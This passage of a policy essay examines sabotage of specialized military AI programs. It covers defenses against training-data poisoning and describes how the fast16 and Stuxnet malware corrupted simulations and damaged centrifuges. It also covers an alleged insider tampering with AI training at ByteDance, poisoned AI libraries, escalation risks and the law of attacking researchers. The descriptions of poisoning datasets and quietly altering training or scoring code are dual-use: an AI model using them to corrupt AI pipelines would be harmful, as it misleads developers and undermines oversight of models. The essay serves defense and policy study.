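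This kind of corruption is easier to undo than a backdoor in the weights, because the program can delete the false record and run the request again. But it must first identify that record. Koilakos and colleagues recommend logging which records the tool used for each design.

### How a program can protect its data

The first defense is knowing where each record came from. Koilakos and colleagues recommend keeping a history of who submitted each protein sequence, how it has changed since and which training sets included it. If a source proves unreliable, the program can remove that source's records and find every model that used them. But a complete history doesn't prove that a record is true, because a trusted contributor may submit false data, or someone may alter a simulation's results before they enter the dataset.

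A program can also compare its working data with a copy that nobody can edit. Computers can do this quickly by calculating a short digital fingerprint of each file, which changes if even one character in the file does. The comparison can't find data that was false when it arrived, and it fails if the program throws away its old copies too soon. *Poisoning the Genome* cites an estimate that detecting poisoned data in healthcare AI could take six to 12 months. If detection took the navy that long and it overwrote its backups every three months, every backup would contain the tampering by the time anyone noticed.

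Automatic screening can help find suspicious records. Liezenga and colleagues built a detector that learns to reconstruct ordinary images and flags any that contain an area it reconstructs badly. Given one poisoned and one clean vehicle image, it ranked the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94% of the time. It looks for visible patches, so it would miss an ordinary picture with a false label. False alarms are also a problem in large datasets. If a similar screen wrongly flagged 1% of six million clean protein records, curators would have 60,000 false alarms to check.

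Testing a model on recordings that weren't in its training data catches general damage better than it catches backdoors. The tests are more useful if a separate team keeps the test recordings and their labels, so that someone who tampers with the training data can't also change the test labels. The navy should also score the model separately on each class of submarine.

A program that needs little compute can search for corrupted data by retraining its model. By the earlier rough estimate, the sonar detector trains in about five minutes on 512 chips. If the navy's recordings came from 20 sources, the navy could train 20 detectors, each leaving out a different source, in under two hours. If removing one source changed the results a lot, engineers would know to inspect that source. They might miss corruption in several sources, though, because the others could still have the same effect after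 one was removed. A program on the scale of Evo 2 could not do this, because each full training run would take months.

Because training is quick, most of the delay from poisoning comes from finding it. Suppose someone corrupts the navy's labels, and the engineers spend six months trying to explain the poor results and another month checking recordings. Retraining adds only minutes, so the delay is about seven months, less whatever useful work they did in the meantime. If nobody notices the corruption, the navy finishes on time, but its detector may fail in use.

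Physical tests can reveal a program's errors without relying on its training data. A protein-design team can make a protein and measure whether it binds to its target, which would expose many bad designs, whether or not sabotage caused them. The navy can send one of its own submarines past the hydrophones and see whether the detector raises an alert. It can't arrange this test with foreign submarines, so for those it depends on the few recordings whose origin it can confirm.

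## What does tampering with research software achieve?

Tampering with research software can waste months of a program's work, because engineers unknowingly act on wrong results. Nobody has shown publicly how much time any weapons or AI program has lost this way. The clearest example of such tampering is fast16, malware with components dated to 2005. Unlike data poisoning, fast16 changed the answers the engineers' software calculated and left their data alone. The security company SentinelOne published the first analysis of it in April 2026, and Symantec followed in May.

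### How fast16 changed results

Bomb designers use simulations to calculate how a design would behave without detonating it. In an implosion bomb, high explosives squeeze a uranium core until a runaway chain reaction can start. The simulation tracks the pressure and density in the core as it shrinks, which helps designers judge whether the explosives would squeeze it enough.

According to Symantec's *Fast16*, the malware altered results only in full-scale simulations of explosions, and only when the simulated density passed 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and Symantec says it reaches 30 only under the shock of an implosion device. A carmaker simulating a crash with the same software would have got correct results, and so would a bomb designer who ran a small test case to check the software.

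Above that density, fast16 made the calculated stress in the uranium too low, and the error grew as the density rose. One form of the tampering would have cut the stress to 1% of its true value if the simulation had reached a density of 60. If the error grew linearly, as Symantec's description suggests, the stress would have been about 3% too low at a density of 31 and 10% too low at 33. David Albright, the physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, said in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that engineers would probably not have found a drop of 1 to 5% unusual. They might therefore have accepted results just above the threshold but been puzzled by results at much higher densities.

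It isn't certain which way the false results would have misled the engineers. Zero Day, drawing on interviews with Albright and the Symantec researchers, reports that fast16 made successful simulations look like failures. But when Symantec tested the tampering, the simulated uranium compressed more than it should have, which could make a poor design look good. Symantec's analysis leaves open whether the engineers saw false failures, false successes or just strange numbers. A false failure would have led them to fix a sound design, while a false success could have led them to build a bad one. Albright doubts that any wrong figures reached a real device.

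### Who wrote fast16, and who was the target?

The two companies differ on which programs fast16 targeted. SentinelOne compared the malware's search patterns with a large collection of software from the period. The closest matches, listed in SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), were LS-DYNA, PKPM and MOHID, which engineers use for tasks such as crash tests, structural analysis and modeling water. Symantec confirmed LS-DYNA and identified a second target, AUTODYN, which simulates explosions. It did not confirm PKPM or MOHID, though it accepts that some of the patterns may belong to other programs. Symantec's list is more reliable because its researchers worked out what the tampering did inside the simulations, while SentinelOne listed candidates.

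The main clue to who wrote fast16 comes from a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency and leaked in 2017. The tool included a list that helped the agency's operators recognize other hackers' software on a target's computer and avoid interfering with it. The entry for fast16 reads "Nothing to see here – carry on". This shows that the agency knew about fast16, but not that the agency wrote it. Zero Day concludes that the United States, Israel or another ally probably wrote it.

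Albright is confident that the target was Iran, where engineers used both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, but can't rule out North Korea or Syria. One difficulty is that a timestamp in the malware reads 30 August 2005, at least a year after Iran closed the Amad Plan. US intelligence later concluded that Iran halted its weapons work in 2003, while Israeli and German agencies believed it started again in 2005. Albright thinks a much smaller effort continued, using only computer simulations. If so, the engineers had no explosive tests to compare with their simulations, so false results could have done more harm than in a program that was still testing.

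Nobody outside the target knows whether its engineers ever found fast16 or how much time they lost to it. One hint that they noticed something comes from Symantec, which found tampering rules for up to ten versions of the simulation software. The attackers seem to have added rules for an older version after those for a newer one. The engineers may have seen odd results, blamed the new version and gone back to the old one, which the attackers then had to cover as well. If so, fast16 disrupted the work, and the attackers knew which version the engineers were using. But Symantec treats this as anecdotal evidence, since it depends on the order in which the attackers added the rules.

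### Stuxnet broke machines

The United States and Israel used Stuxnet against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz from 2007. It interfered with the plant's control software to break the centrifuges, which spin at about 63,000 revolutions a minute. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that an early version let pressure build up inside them. A later version made them spin about a third too fast for 15 minutes, then slowed them sharply about a month afterward. The operators' screens would have shown normal readings throughout.

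There is more evidence about Stuxnet's effect than about fast16's because international inspectors could count centrifuges. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of those installed. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) calls Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation. Up to 10% of centrifuges of this type broke each year anyway. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose in the same months, though it stayed far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce.

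Langner estimates that Stuxnet set Iran back by two years, but says the actual outcome is unclear. Langner thinks the attackers wanted to wear out the centrifuges slowly and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. Destroying every running centrifuge at once would not have caused a longer delay, because in the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 and had another 5,000 in stock.

Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London has argued that Stuxnet may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could then fix. According to a summary of her argument in Physics Today, *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), Iran had more centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels after Stuxnet was discovered than before. Intelligence agencies disagreed with her. The growth is inconclusive because Iran might have expanded faster without the attack.

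For an AI program, fast16 is a closer comparison than Stuxnet. Iran could replace a broken centrifuge from its stock, but engineers cannot recover six months spent following false results.

The comparison has limits. Two simulation programs should give nearly the same answer to the same physics problem, so a large difference suggests that one of them is faulty. AI developers often don't know how well a new model ought to perform, and most of their experiments disappoint them anyway, so they would more readily believe a failure caused by sabotage. On the other hand, a navy can try its sonar detector on one of its own submarines, a real-world check that bomb designers working only on computers don't have.

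### The ByteDance intern

The best-known allegation of sabotage inside an AI company concerns an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The company says it dismissed the intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a model's training, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. It alleges that the intern, a doctoral student unhappy with how the company allocated resources, tampered with the project's code in June and July 2024.

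Posts on Chinese social media described much greater harm. Fortune (2024) reports that some put the damage at up to $10 million and others accused the intern of attending meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless." ByteDance called the damage claims exaggerated. The company said the interference affected a research project in its commercial technology team but no official projects or other business, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). A company competing hard in AI has reasons to play down such damage, and anonymous posts are weak evidence that it was large.

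ByteDance then sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, plus expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) notes that Chinese companies often sue employees but rarely sue interns or seek so much money. The claim is about a ninth of the largest rumored loss. A company can ask for more than it lost or more than an intern could pay, so the claim is not an independent measure of the damage.

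The allegations are unproven and do not involve a foreign state. But if ByteDance's account is right, one junior person with legitimate access disrupted a project for up to two months at one of China's largest technology companies. A small program might have fewer people able to notice tampering, although each would know more of the code.

### Compromised shared software

An outsider would find it harder to use fast16's method against an AI team's own code. LS-DYNA's makers released new versions only occasionally, yet the attackers still had to keep up with as many as ten. An AI team may change its training code every day, so tampering written for one version might not work a few days later. The libraries that this code relies on, which thousands of teams download from public sites, change less, and anyone can study them.

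Criminals have already tampered with such libraries. In December 2024, hackers slipped code for mining cryptocurrency into Ultralytics, a popular library for detecting objects in images. In March 2026, others published two altered versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, with hidden code that stole passwords and access keys. The maintainers of both libraries withdrew the bad releases within days.

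Both attacks show that hackers can get code onto the computers of many AI teams at once, though neither was meant to make anyone's model worse. Stolen keys could let an intruder come back later to change a particular team's work. Quiet tampering might also last longer than theft or mining, because it doesn't have to send data out or slow the computers down. But if the code went to thousands of users, each would have a chance to find it.

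A program can avoid many of these attacks by waiting two weeks before installing new releases, except those that fix urgent security flaws. A secret navy program probably keeps its computers off the internet, which would stop hidden code from sending out passwords but not from altering results.

### Why a quiet error can cost more than a crash

When software crashes, engineers know something is wrong and roughly when it started. They fix the fault, go back to the last saved copy of the weights and perhaps lose a day of work.

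Suppose instead that someone alters the code that scores the navy's sonar detectors so that the best designs look mediocre. Over six months, the team tests 1,000 designs and drops the best ones. Once it discovers the tampering, it can retrain all 1,000 in about three and a half days, at five minutes each on 512 chips. But it has lost six months following the wrong designs, and the false scores may have led it to order unsuitable hydrophones or move people to other work.

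If the team can't tell when the tampering began, it has to doubt every earlier result, including the correct ones. Albright thinks fast16 could have set engineers against one another as they tried to fix a problem that didn't exist. Zero Day describes a similar effect after Stuxnet was discovered, when Iranian engineers had reason to suspect sabotage behind any fault. Checking ordinary faults for sabotage takes time even after the attacker has gone.

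News of old sabotage could have some of the same effect. Antiy, a Chinese security company, treats SentinelOne's publication of its analysis of fast16 as a show of force in *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*. That is a hostile guess about the motive, and the analysis also helps defenders recognize similar malware. But regardless of who published it or why, a government that reads about fast16 may well order its scientists to recheck years of calculations.

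### How a program can catch quiet errors

The most direct check is to repeat important calculations on a separate system, which SentinelOne says would have foiled fast16. The attackers seem to have expected this, because fast16 spread to other computers on the same network, where an engineer repeating the calculation would probably have got the same wrong answer. The second system therefore needs its own network, its own copies of the software and preferably different administrators. It also has to run the real calculation at full size, since fast16 didn't affect small ones.

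AI training makes the comparison harder, because two runs rarely give the same model even without tampering. If the accuracy of the navy's detector typically varies by about one percentage point from run to run, and tampering lowers it by one point, comparing one run on each system would reveal almost nothing. With 16 runs on each, which would take under three hours in total, the navy would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Detecting a drop of half a point would take four times as many runs, or about 11 hours. A team training models the size of Evo 2 would need more than ten years for the 32-run comparison, so it would have to check smaller pieces of its work, such as whether both systems calculate the same result from the same batch of data.

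If a team stores each result with the exact code and libraries that produced it, and an intruder can't edit these version records, the team has to throw away only the results that a bad library affected. A history of each data record limits the loss from tampered data in the same way.

A team can also wipe its computers and rebuild everything from trusted copies, either after an attack or on a regular schedule. It needs to replace the operating system as well as the research software. Fast16 altered the simulation programs as the computer loaded them, so an engineer who checked a program's file on a clean computer would have found nothing wrong. Reinstalling the program, or going back to an older version as the engineers may have done, would not have removed the malware.

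Ordinary security helps too. Fast16 was built not to install itself automatically on a computer with any of 18 security products, presumably because its developers feared detection. Some evidence of sabotage also doesn't pass through a computer. Langner points out that staff at Natanz could have heard the centrifuges slowing down and speeding up if they had taken off their protective headsets. The navy can get similar evidence from its trials at sea. If the detector does much better there than its scores predicted, the scoring code may be at fault.

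All these checks take people and computers away from research. A team of thirty can't recompute everything, so it would do best to check the results that its biggest decisions depend on, such as the choice of a final design.

### Does AI help the attacker or the defender?

AI has already helped defenders understand old sabotage. A SentinelOne researcher found fast16 in 2019 in a public collection of suspicious files, where it had gone unnoticed for two years. Zero Day reports that he and a colleague tried for years to work out what it did and succeeded only after using AI. Symantec doesn't know whether a modern version of fast16 exists, but anyone who found one now could probably decipher it much faster.

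Attackers can use the same ability. Amir (2026), in *How the mighty have fallen*, reports that someone has recreated Stuxnet's source code, apparently with help from AI, and posted it online. Stuxnet was written to sabotage centrifuges, so its code would be useless against a sonar program. The greater danger is that attackers use AI to find unknown flaws in an AI team's software, which would let them break in with fewer experts.

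Attackers need detailed knowledge of their target as well as access to it. Symantec was struck by how much fast16's developers knew about simulating nuclear explosions, and Langner argues that Stuxnet's developers needed knowledge of the plant that they could not have got from its computers alone. AI can supply general expertise in physics or machine learning, but it can't identify which of the navy's experiments matter most unless the attacker has already stolen the team's plans.

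The navy can give AI its complete code and ask it to look for flaws, while an outside attacker may see only the public libraries. The navy can also have AI agents write a second version of the scoring code and compare the two sets of scores. Paying people to write everything twice used to be too expensive for most teams. Someone still has to investigate when the scores disagree, the agents might make the same mistake in both versions, and code that no person has read gives an insider more places to hide a change.

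AI probably helps a small, careful program more than it helps someone trying to secretly corrupt that program's results. The program has a limited amount of code to check and can repeat its experiments. AI could help the attacker more if the team installs new libraries as soon as they appear, lets agents change its code without review and runs every check on the same network.

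## How could such sabotage hit the wrong program or start a wider conflict?

A state that sabotages a specialized AI program may attack the wrong program, and it may not know afterward what the attack did. The victim may retaliate, possibly against people and places that have nothing to do with AI. Most of the evidence on retaliation comes from Iran, where the order of events is usually clear but what caused them is not.

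### Missed programs and false alarms

According to the AI Frontiers essay on deterring superintelligence, a state watching a rival's AI can miss a dangerous program until it is too late to act, or mistake a harmless program for a dangerous one and attack it. In the essay's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage what it believes is a race for superintelligence, but China is only preparing to launch a national cloud computing service.

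Chips, compute and data centers are the easiest signs to watch, but the essay argues that they can mislead, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations when it released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek had needed much less money and infrastructure than American developers.

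A small program may show none of the easy signs. The navy could train its sonar detector on servers that fit in one room. Its engineers might publish genuine papers on ship noise, and a port could use nearly the same model to count ferries. A protein-design model is even more ambiguous, because its users could look for a medicine or a toxin with the same weights. Such a program is military because of how people plan to use it, and satellite images can't show those plans.

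False alarms are a bigger problem when harmless programs far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose 1,000 teams in a rival country train models on underwater sound, and five of them secretly work on finding submarines. An intelligence agency correctly identifies four of the five and wrongly suspects only 5% of the others. Of its 54 suspects, 50 are harmless. Even if it wrongly suspected only 1%, it would suspect ten harmless teams and four dangerous ones.

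Fear makes false alarms more likely to lead to an attack. According to AI Frontiers, a government that thinks it could be defeated if it overlooks a rival's program may prefer to strike on weak evidence, especially if it expects the rival to reason the same way and strike first. Each side also has an incentive to hide its progress, which leaves the other with less evidence. Spying could help, but a navy that finds an intruder in its network can't easily tell whether the intruder came to look, steal or prepare for sabotage.

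A state watching a small program may have more time than this argument implies. A sonar detector threatens submarines only once the navy has hydrophones in the right waters and crews who can act on the alerts, and outsiders can see some of these preparations. The RAND researcher Mazarr similarly argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that many advantages from advanced AI will take years to become tangible, because people have to validate discoveries and manufacture products. A government that waited for signs of deployment would raise fewer false alarms, but by then the model would exist and the navy could have copied it.

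### When one building serves many programs

Even an attacker that has found the right program may hit others that share its building, computers or data. On 6 April 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, an airstrike hit the computing center of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The university's president (2026) wrote that the strike destroyed servers and research data collected over decades. According to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026), the center supported Iran's AI platform and other digital services.

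The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026) notes that the United States, the European Union and Britain had sanctioned the university over alleged cooperation with military and nuclear organizations. The attackers may therefore have hit military work, but nobody has published a list of what was on the servers. Everyone who kept data there could have lost it, whatever they studied.

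Ramezani (2026) points out in *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets* that outsiders can't check or contest the intelligence behind such strikes. Israel said another Iranian campus served as "a civilian cover" for weapons development. That may be true, but a mistaken government could make the same claim.

Tampering with shared data can do harm over a wider area than a bomb, because false records in a public protein database could also mislead teams in the attacker's own country.

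### Not knowing whether it worked

Corrupting a program's data or code may leave no visible damage, whereas satellites can photograph the ruins left by a missile strike. International inspectors could count the centrifuges that Iran replaced after Stuxnet, but no inspector visits a sonar laboratory. Nobody has publicly established what fast16 did to its target's work.

An attacker can learn little from a delay, because research often runs late. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that its tampering with the navy's data took hold. If it did, the navy has an 80% chance of postponing its sea trials, but half of such programs postpone their trials even without tampering. If the rival learns of a postponement, it should raise its estimate only to about 62%. If the trials begin on time, the estimate should fall to about 29%, so the detector could still be faulty.

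If the rival wrongly thinks the tampering worked, it may send submarines past a detector that the navy has already repaired. It may also turn to more violent methods against a program that has already stalled, because it wrongly thinks the tampering failed.

This uncertainty also weakens threats of sabotage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state can't credibly threaten sabotage unless it is confident the sabotage would succeed. They contrast attacks on AI, which are largely untried, with nuclear weapons, whose effects nobody doubts.

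Uncertainty can help an attacker too. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that China could plant hidden code in American AI training or merely claim to have done so. Either might stop the United States from trusting its own models with sensitive military tasks. Bluffing takes almost no effort, but the bluffer can no longer deny involvement. A bluff should also work less well against a small program, which can retrain its model from trusted copies in minutes.

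### What followed the attacks on Iran's scientists

In February 2012, about a month after the last in a series of killings of Iranian nuclear scientists, a magnetic bomb exploded on a car in New Delhi, wounding the wife of Israel's defense attaché and the driver. According to Iran International, Israeli and Indian media said a motorcyclist had attached the bomb and noted that the attack resembled some of those on the scientists. The timing and method fit retaliation in kind, but they don't prove who ordered the bombing, and Iran denied involvement.

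In early December 2020, days after attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the country to enrich uranium to 20% and to restrict inspections unless other countries eased sanctions. Iran began enriching to that level in January 2021. But lawmakers had been working on the bill before Fakhrizadeh died, partly in response to American sanctions, so the killing probably sped up the law more than it caused it.

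The costliest strike on Israeli science came on 15 June 2025, when two ballistic missiles hit the Weizmann Institute of Science, a research university south of Tel Aviv. Two days earlier, Israel's opening attack had killed nine Iranian scientists. The institute's *Rebuilding life out of loss* (2025) reports that the missiles damaged about 60 buildings and halted 52 laboratories, nearly a fifth of its scientific work. Nobody died. The institute expects rebuilding to take years and cost $500 million.

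Some of the losses were permanent. A cancer laboratory lost all its clinical samples. Doctors could send most of them again, but six were irreplaceable, including one from a child with a rare brain tumor. A team that analyzed microscope images was working again within days, helped by a few surviving computers, but the unit's microscopes would take months to replace. An AI program that kept copies of its data elsewhere might also recover within days, unless it depended on unique samples.

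The order of events suggests revenge, and an Israeli biologist whose laboratory was destroyed called the strike "a moral victory" for Iran (The Independent, 2025). But an official in the Supreme Leader's office, who confirmed that Iran had aimed at the Weizmann Institute, called it the brain of Israel's science and technology and alleged that it did nuclear, missile and biological research (Iran International, *Iran struck key Israeli defense and research sites in June, official says*, 2025). Iran International's report found no public sign that the missiles had hit any defense project. Iran may have wanted both to take revenge and to damage Israeli research.

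Israel has also accused Iran of plotting against individual scientists. In October 2024, Israeli police and the Shin Bet security service said they had arrested seven people suspected of planning to kill a nuclear scientist for Iran. These are one side's accusations, and they don't establish whether Iran was avenging its own scientists.

In 2026, after strikes that Iran said had damaged two of its universities, the Revolutionary Guard declared American and Israeli universities in the region legitimate targets. According to Times Higher Education's *Iran attack threat prompts US universities to take precautions* (2026), the Guard said American-linked campuses could face retaliation unless Washington formally condemned the attacks. Ramezani describes how the American University of Beirut then moved its teaching online for two days and a university in Jordan suspended in-person classes. Neither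 university had any known part in the original strikes. This is the clearest case of an attack on one country's research leading to a threat against another's, because Iran itself made the connection.

Iran also struck data centers in countries that had not attacked it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that drones or missiles hit three Amazon facilities in early March and disrupted banking and payments. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* judges it highly likely that the strikes in the United Arab Emirates were deliberate. IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* reports that in April the Guard claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai and to have hit Amazon's in Bahrain again, "in response to the killing of Iranians". IntelliNews could not verify the claim. The Guard meant deaths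 in the war generally, not only those of scientists.

Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, thinks Iran wanted to create doubts about the Emirates' AI plans but failed. Even so, a war fought largely over a nuclear program had spread to commercial computing in the Gulf within days.

### Lost diplomacy and harder inspections

Tobey wrote in 2012 that killing nuclear scientists could provoke retaliation, make a diplomatic settlement less likely, and make it harder for international inspectors to monitor a secret program.

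Events in 2025 fit both of these warnings. American and Iranian negotiators did not hold the meeting they had planned for 15 June because Israel attacked two days earlier. The day after the ceasefire, Iran's parliament voted 221 to none, with one abstention, to suspend cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. By early August, according to Iran International, the agency had no inspectors in the country. But Israel and the United States had also bombed nuclear sites, so these setbacks can't be blamed on the killings alone. The damage to diplomacy also wasn't permanent, because Iran agreed to a deal to halt the next war in June 2026.

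AI has no international inspectorate, and killing researchers could make it harder to create one. A state whose researchers had been killed would probably refuse to tell foreign inspectors who worked on a program or to let them interview staff. For a small program, those interviews might be the only good way to check its purpose, since inspectors would learn little from counting its chips. The attacking state could therefore find it harder to learn about later programs.

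### Rivals who can reach each other's researchers

Israel could attack Iran's scientists repeatedly while Iran struggled to respond in kind. The United States, China and Russia are better matched. Their AI researchers publish under their own names and often travel, and each government has capable intelligence services. If one of them began killing another's researchers, it would have to expect the same in return.

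The Cold War offers limited support for the idea that fear of reprisals encourages restraint. The historian Alex Wellerstein could think of almost no killings of nuclear scientists in that period, although the American and Soviet governments both had strong motives to slow each other's weapons work. They may have feared reprisals, but they may also have doubted that killing a few scientists would help, or been unable to reach the right ones.

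The restraint might not be equal on both sides. AI Frontiers argues that China can watch people within its borders more closely than the United States can, which makes American AI projects easier to spy on. If they are also easier to attack physically, an open country has more to lose from states attacking each other's researchers. Delaney also notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't otherwise compete. A state with few important AI researchers would have less to fear from an exchange of attacks.

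Nuclear weapons make any mistake more dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States said in 2018 it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Tampering with one sonar model would fall far below that threshold. But a navy that found its submarine detector had been sabotaged might suspect that a rival was about to position its submarines for an attack, and it would have to decide how to respond before it knew whether that was true.

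### Arguments over deterrence by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to prevent such crises by making sabotage an expected response to dangerous projects. Its critics think it would make these crises more likely.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made some of the earliest objections in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. As Mazarr later summarized them, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of the other's AI sites without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. The strike model described earlier requires hitting only several dozen sites, but the other objections don't depend on the number of targets. They are that neither country would know when to strike, and that each would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could lead to a standoff where one misreading starts a war.

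Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, visible in time to react, and usually easy to trace to a country. AI progress comes in small steps, so a state can keep advancing without crossing an obvious line. Advanced AI could also help attackers imitate another country's hackers. They add that a rival could deter the sabotage by threatening severe retaliation.

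Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this comparison applies the wrong test, because MAIM is preventive and doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who attacked. They propose one clear line, the point at which AI systems take over AI research entirely, and expect superintelligence to follow months or years later. They also argue that vague lines can deter, since no rival has taken down the US power grid even though the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would bring nuclear retaliation.

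The RAND commentary argues that a state gains little by giving in, because stopping its program to avoid sabotage means losing the program anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is still useful, because a state that presses on must spend money protecting its project, may choose less risky methods, and reveals its intentions if it refuses to negotiate. They also say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create, and that an unrestrained race would be worse.

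These replies are much weaker for small programs. A sonar model will never take over AI research, so the proposed line doesn't apply to it. Small programs are also easy to protect, since an offline copy of the data and a second person who understands it may be enough. And thousands of specialized programs already exist without causing international crises, so threatening them would create a new danger.

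A defender of MAIM partly conceded this in a comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article. The defender wrote that states are fully able to cripple projects that need "vast centralization of compute", but that they might have to agree to keep their chips centralized if AI came to need fewer of them. Large AI companies might accept such a rule under pressure from their governments, but a navy with a few dozen servers would have little reason to.

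Delaney has estimated probabilities for the original argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These estimates are personal judgments about general-purpose AI. For a specialized program, the first probability would usually be far lower, because few such programs could threaten a great power's independence.

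Some critics want states to rely on resilience instead. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and that each protect its own systems well enough to make an attack pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes a similar approach, inspired by the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. Resilience suits small programs because they are cheap to protect. But Mazarr's measures include hiding and dispersing parts of an AI system, and a hidden program is more likely to set off a false alarm.

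### Which attacks are most likely to escalate?

Attacks on people, data and chips differ in how easily the attacker can deny them, limit the harm and undo it later.

| | Killing researchers | Corrupting data or code | Destroying chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the attacker deny it? | For a time, if done covertly | Usually, because it can look like an error | Not after a missile strike, but perhaps after a fire or cyberattack |
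| Can it be kept limited? | Rarely | Yes in a closed archive, no in a shared database | Only if nobody else depends on the building |
| Can anyone reverse it? | No | Often, if the team finds the change and has clean copies | Mostly, by buying new chips |

Killing researchers carries the greatest risk of escalation. It is irreversible, relatives and bystanders often die too, and the victims' government faces public pressure to respond. The attacker may not be able to deny its role for long, since analysts now generally blame Israel for the attacks on Iran's scientists.

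Delaney ranks repeated killings of leading AI researchers as less severe than missile strikes on data centers. That order makes sense for a campaign against dozens of American sites, but it is less convincing for a specialized program, where the alternative to killing researchers might be a night strike on one small server room. The strike would still violate another country's territory, but the attacker could try to avoid casualties, and the owner could replace the servers. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building data centers in remote areas partly to limit casualties. Researchers live in cities with their families, so no similar measure would protect bystanders from attacks on them.

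Of these attacks, corrupting data or code is the least likely to provoke an immediate response, because the victim may not notice for months and may never identify the attacker. Nobody has proved who wrote fast16, though it is two decades old. Tampering is also the only one of these attacks that the attacker can help to undo. During a crisis, the attacker could tell the navy which records it had changed, though the navy would still have to check whether the list was complete.

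The same features could make tampering more common. A government that would never order a killing might approve a change to a dataset, especially if it expected no consequences. A country whose program fails may blame the wrong country, or blame sabotage for its own mistakes. If a navy analyst accidentally mislabels three recordings and the detector fails at sea, investigators who know that rivals tamper with such data may blame one of them, and their government could retaliate for an attack that never happened.

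## Does the law allow attacks on researchers, data and code, and can they be morally justified?

In peacetime, a state that kills a foreign scientist commits murder and breaches the other country's sovereignty. During an armed conflict, most legal experts think civilian weapons researchers are still protected from attack, although some would make exceptions for the most important ones. Military data and code have much less protection. Killing a researcher can be morally justified only if the threat is both serious and likely, and an unfinished AI program rarely poses such a threat.

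### Peacetime

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another's territory or political independence. In *Science Under the Gun*, an essay on the killings in Iran, Garren (2016) adds that states have a general duty not to take life wrongfully, which rules out summary executions abroad. McMahan (2012) notes in the philosophical essay *Targeted Killing* that the law doesn't let soldiers kill even another country's soldiers unless the two states are at war. A civilian who designs sonar models has at least as much protection.

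The main exception is self-defense, which the Charter allows after an armed attack. Some lawyers would also let a state strike first if an attack is imminent, often using a nineteenth-century test under which the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". *Striking Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), an open letter by a group of international lawyers, argued that Israel's attack of June 2025 failed even this test, because Iran had not attacked and nobody had shown that it was about to. The letter also noted that the UN Security Council condemned Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's reactor. An attack on a sonar detector still in development would fail the test more clearly, since the detector's owner couldn't use it for months or years.

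Israel mainly argues that it was already at war. Its foreign ministry's legal overview, reprinted in the law journal JUSTICE (2026), describes an armed conflict with Iran that had lasted for years. On this view, the June operation was a new phase of that conflict and needed no separate justification. The ministry adds that the operation would have met the conditions for self-defense anyway. In the same issue, Zipperstein and Tucker similarly argue that even if the operation began a new war, Israel could strike first against an imminent nuclear and missile threat.

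The argument from an existing conflict would be hard to use against most AI programs. The United States, China and Russia spy on one another and break into one another's computers, but they are not at war with one another, so peacetime law would apply if one of them killed another's AI researcher.

Just Security's *Expert Q&A* on the 2026 Iran war explains that the rules for fighting a war bind both sides equally, whichever started it. A state can therefore choose lawful targets in a war it started illegally, or commit war crimes while fighting in self-defense.

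### When can an enemy attack a civilian researcher?

In war, an enemy may attack members of the armed forces at almost any time, whatever their job, so an army officer who writes software is a lawful target. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. No treaty defines that phrase. The usual starting point is *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, guidance that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) issued in 2009 after years of expert meetings.

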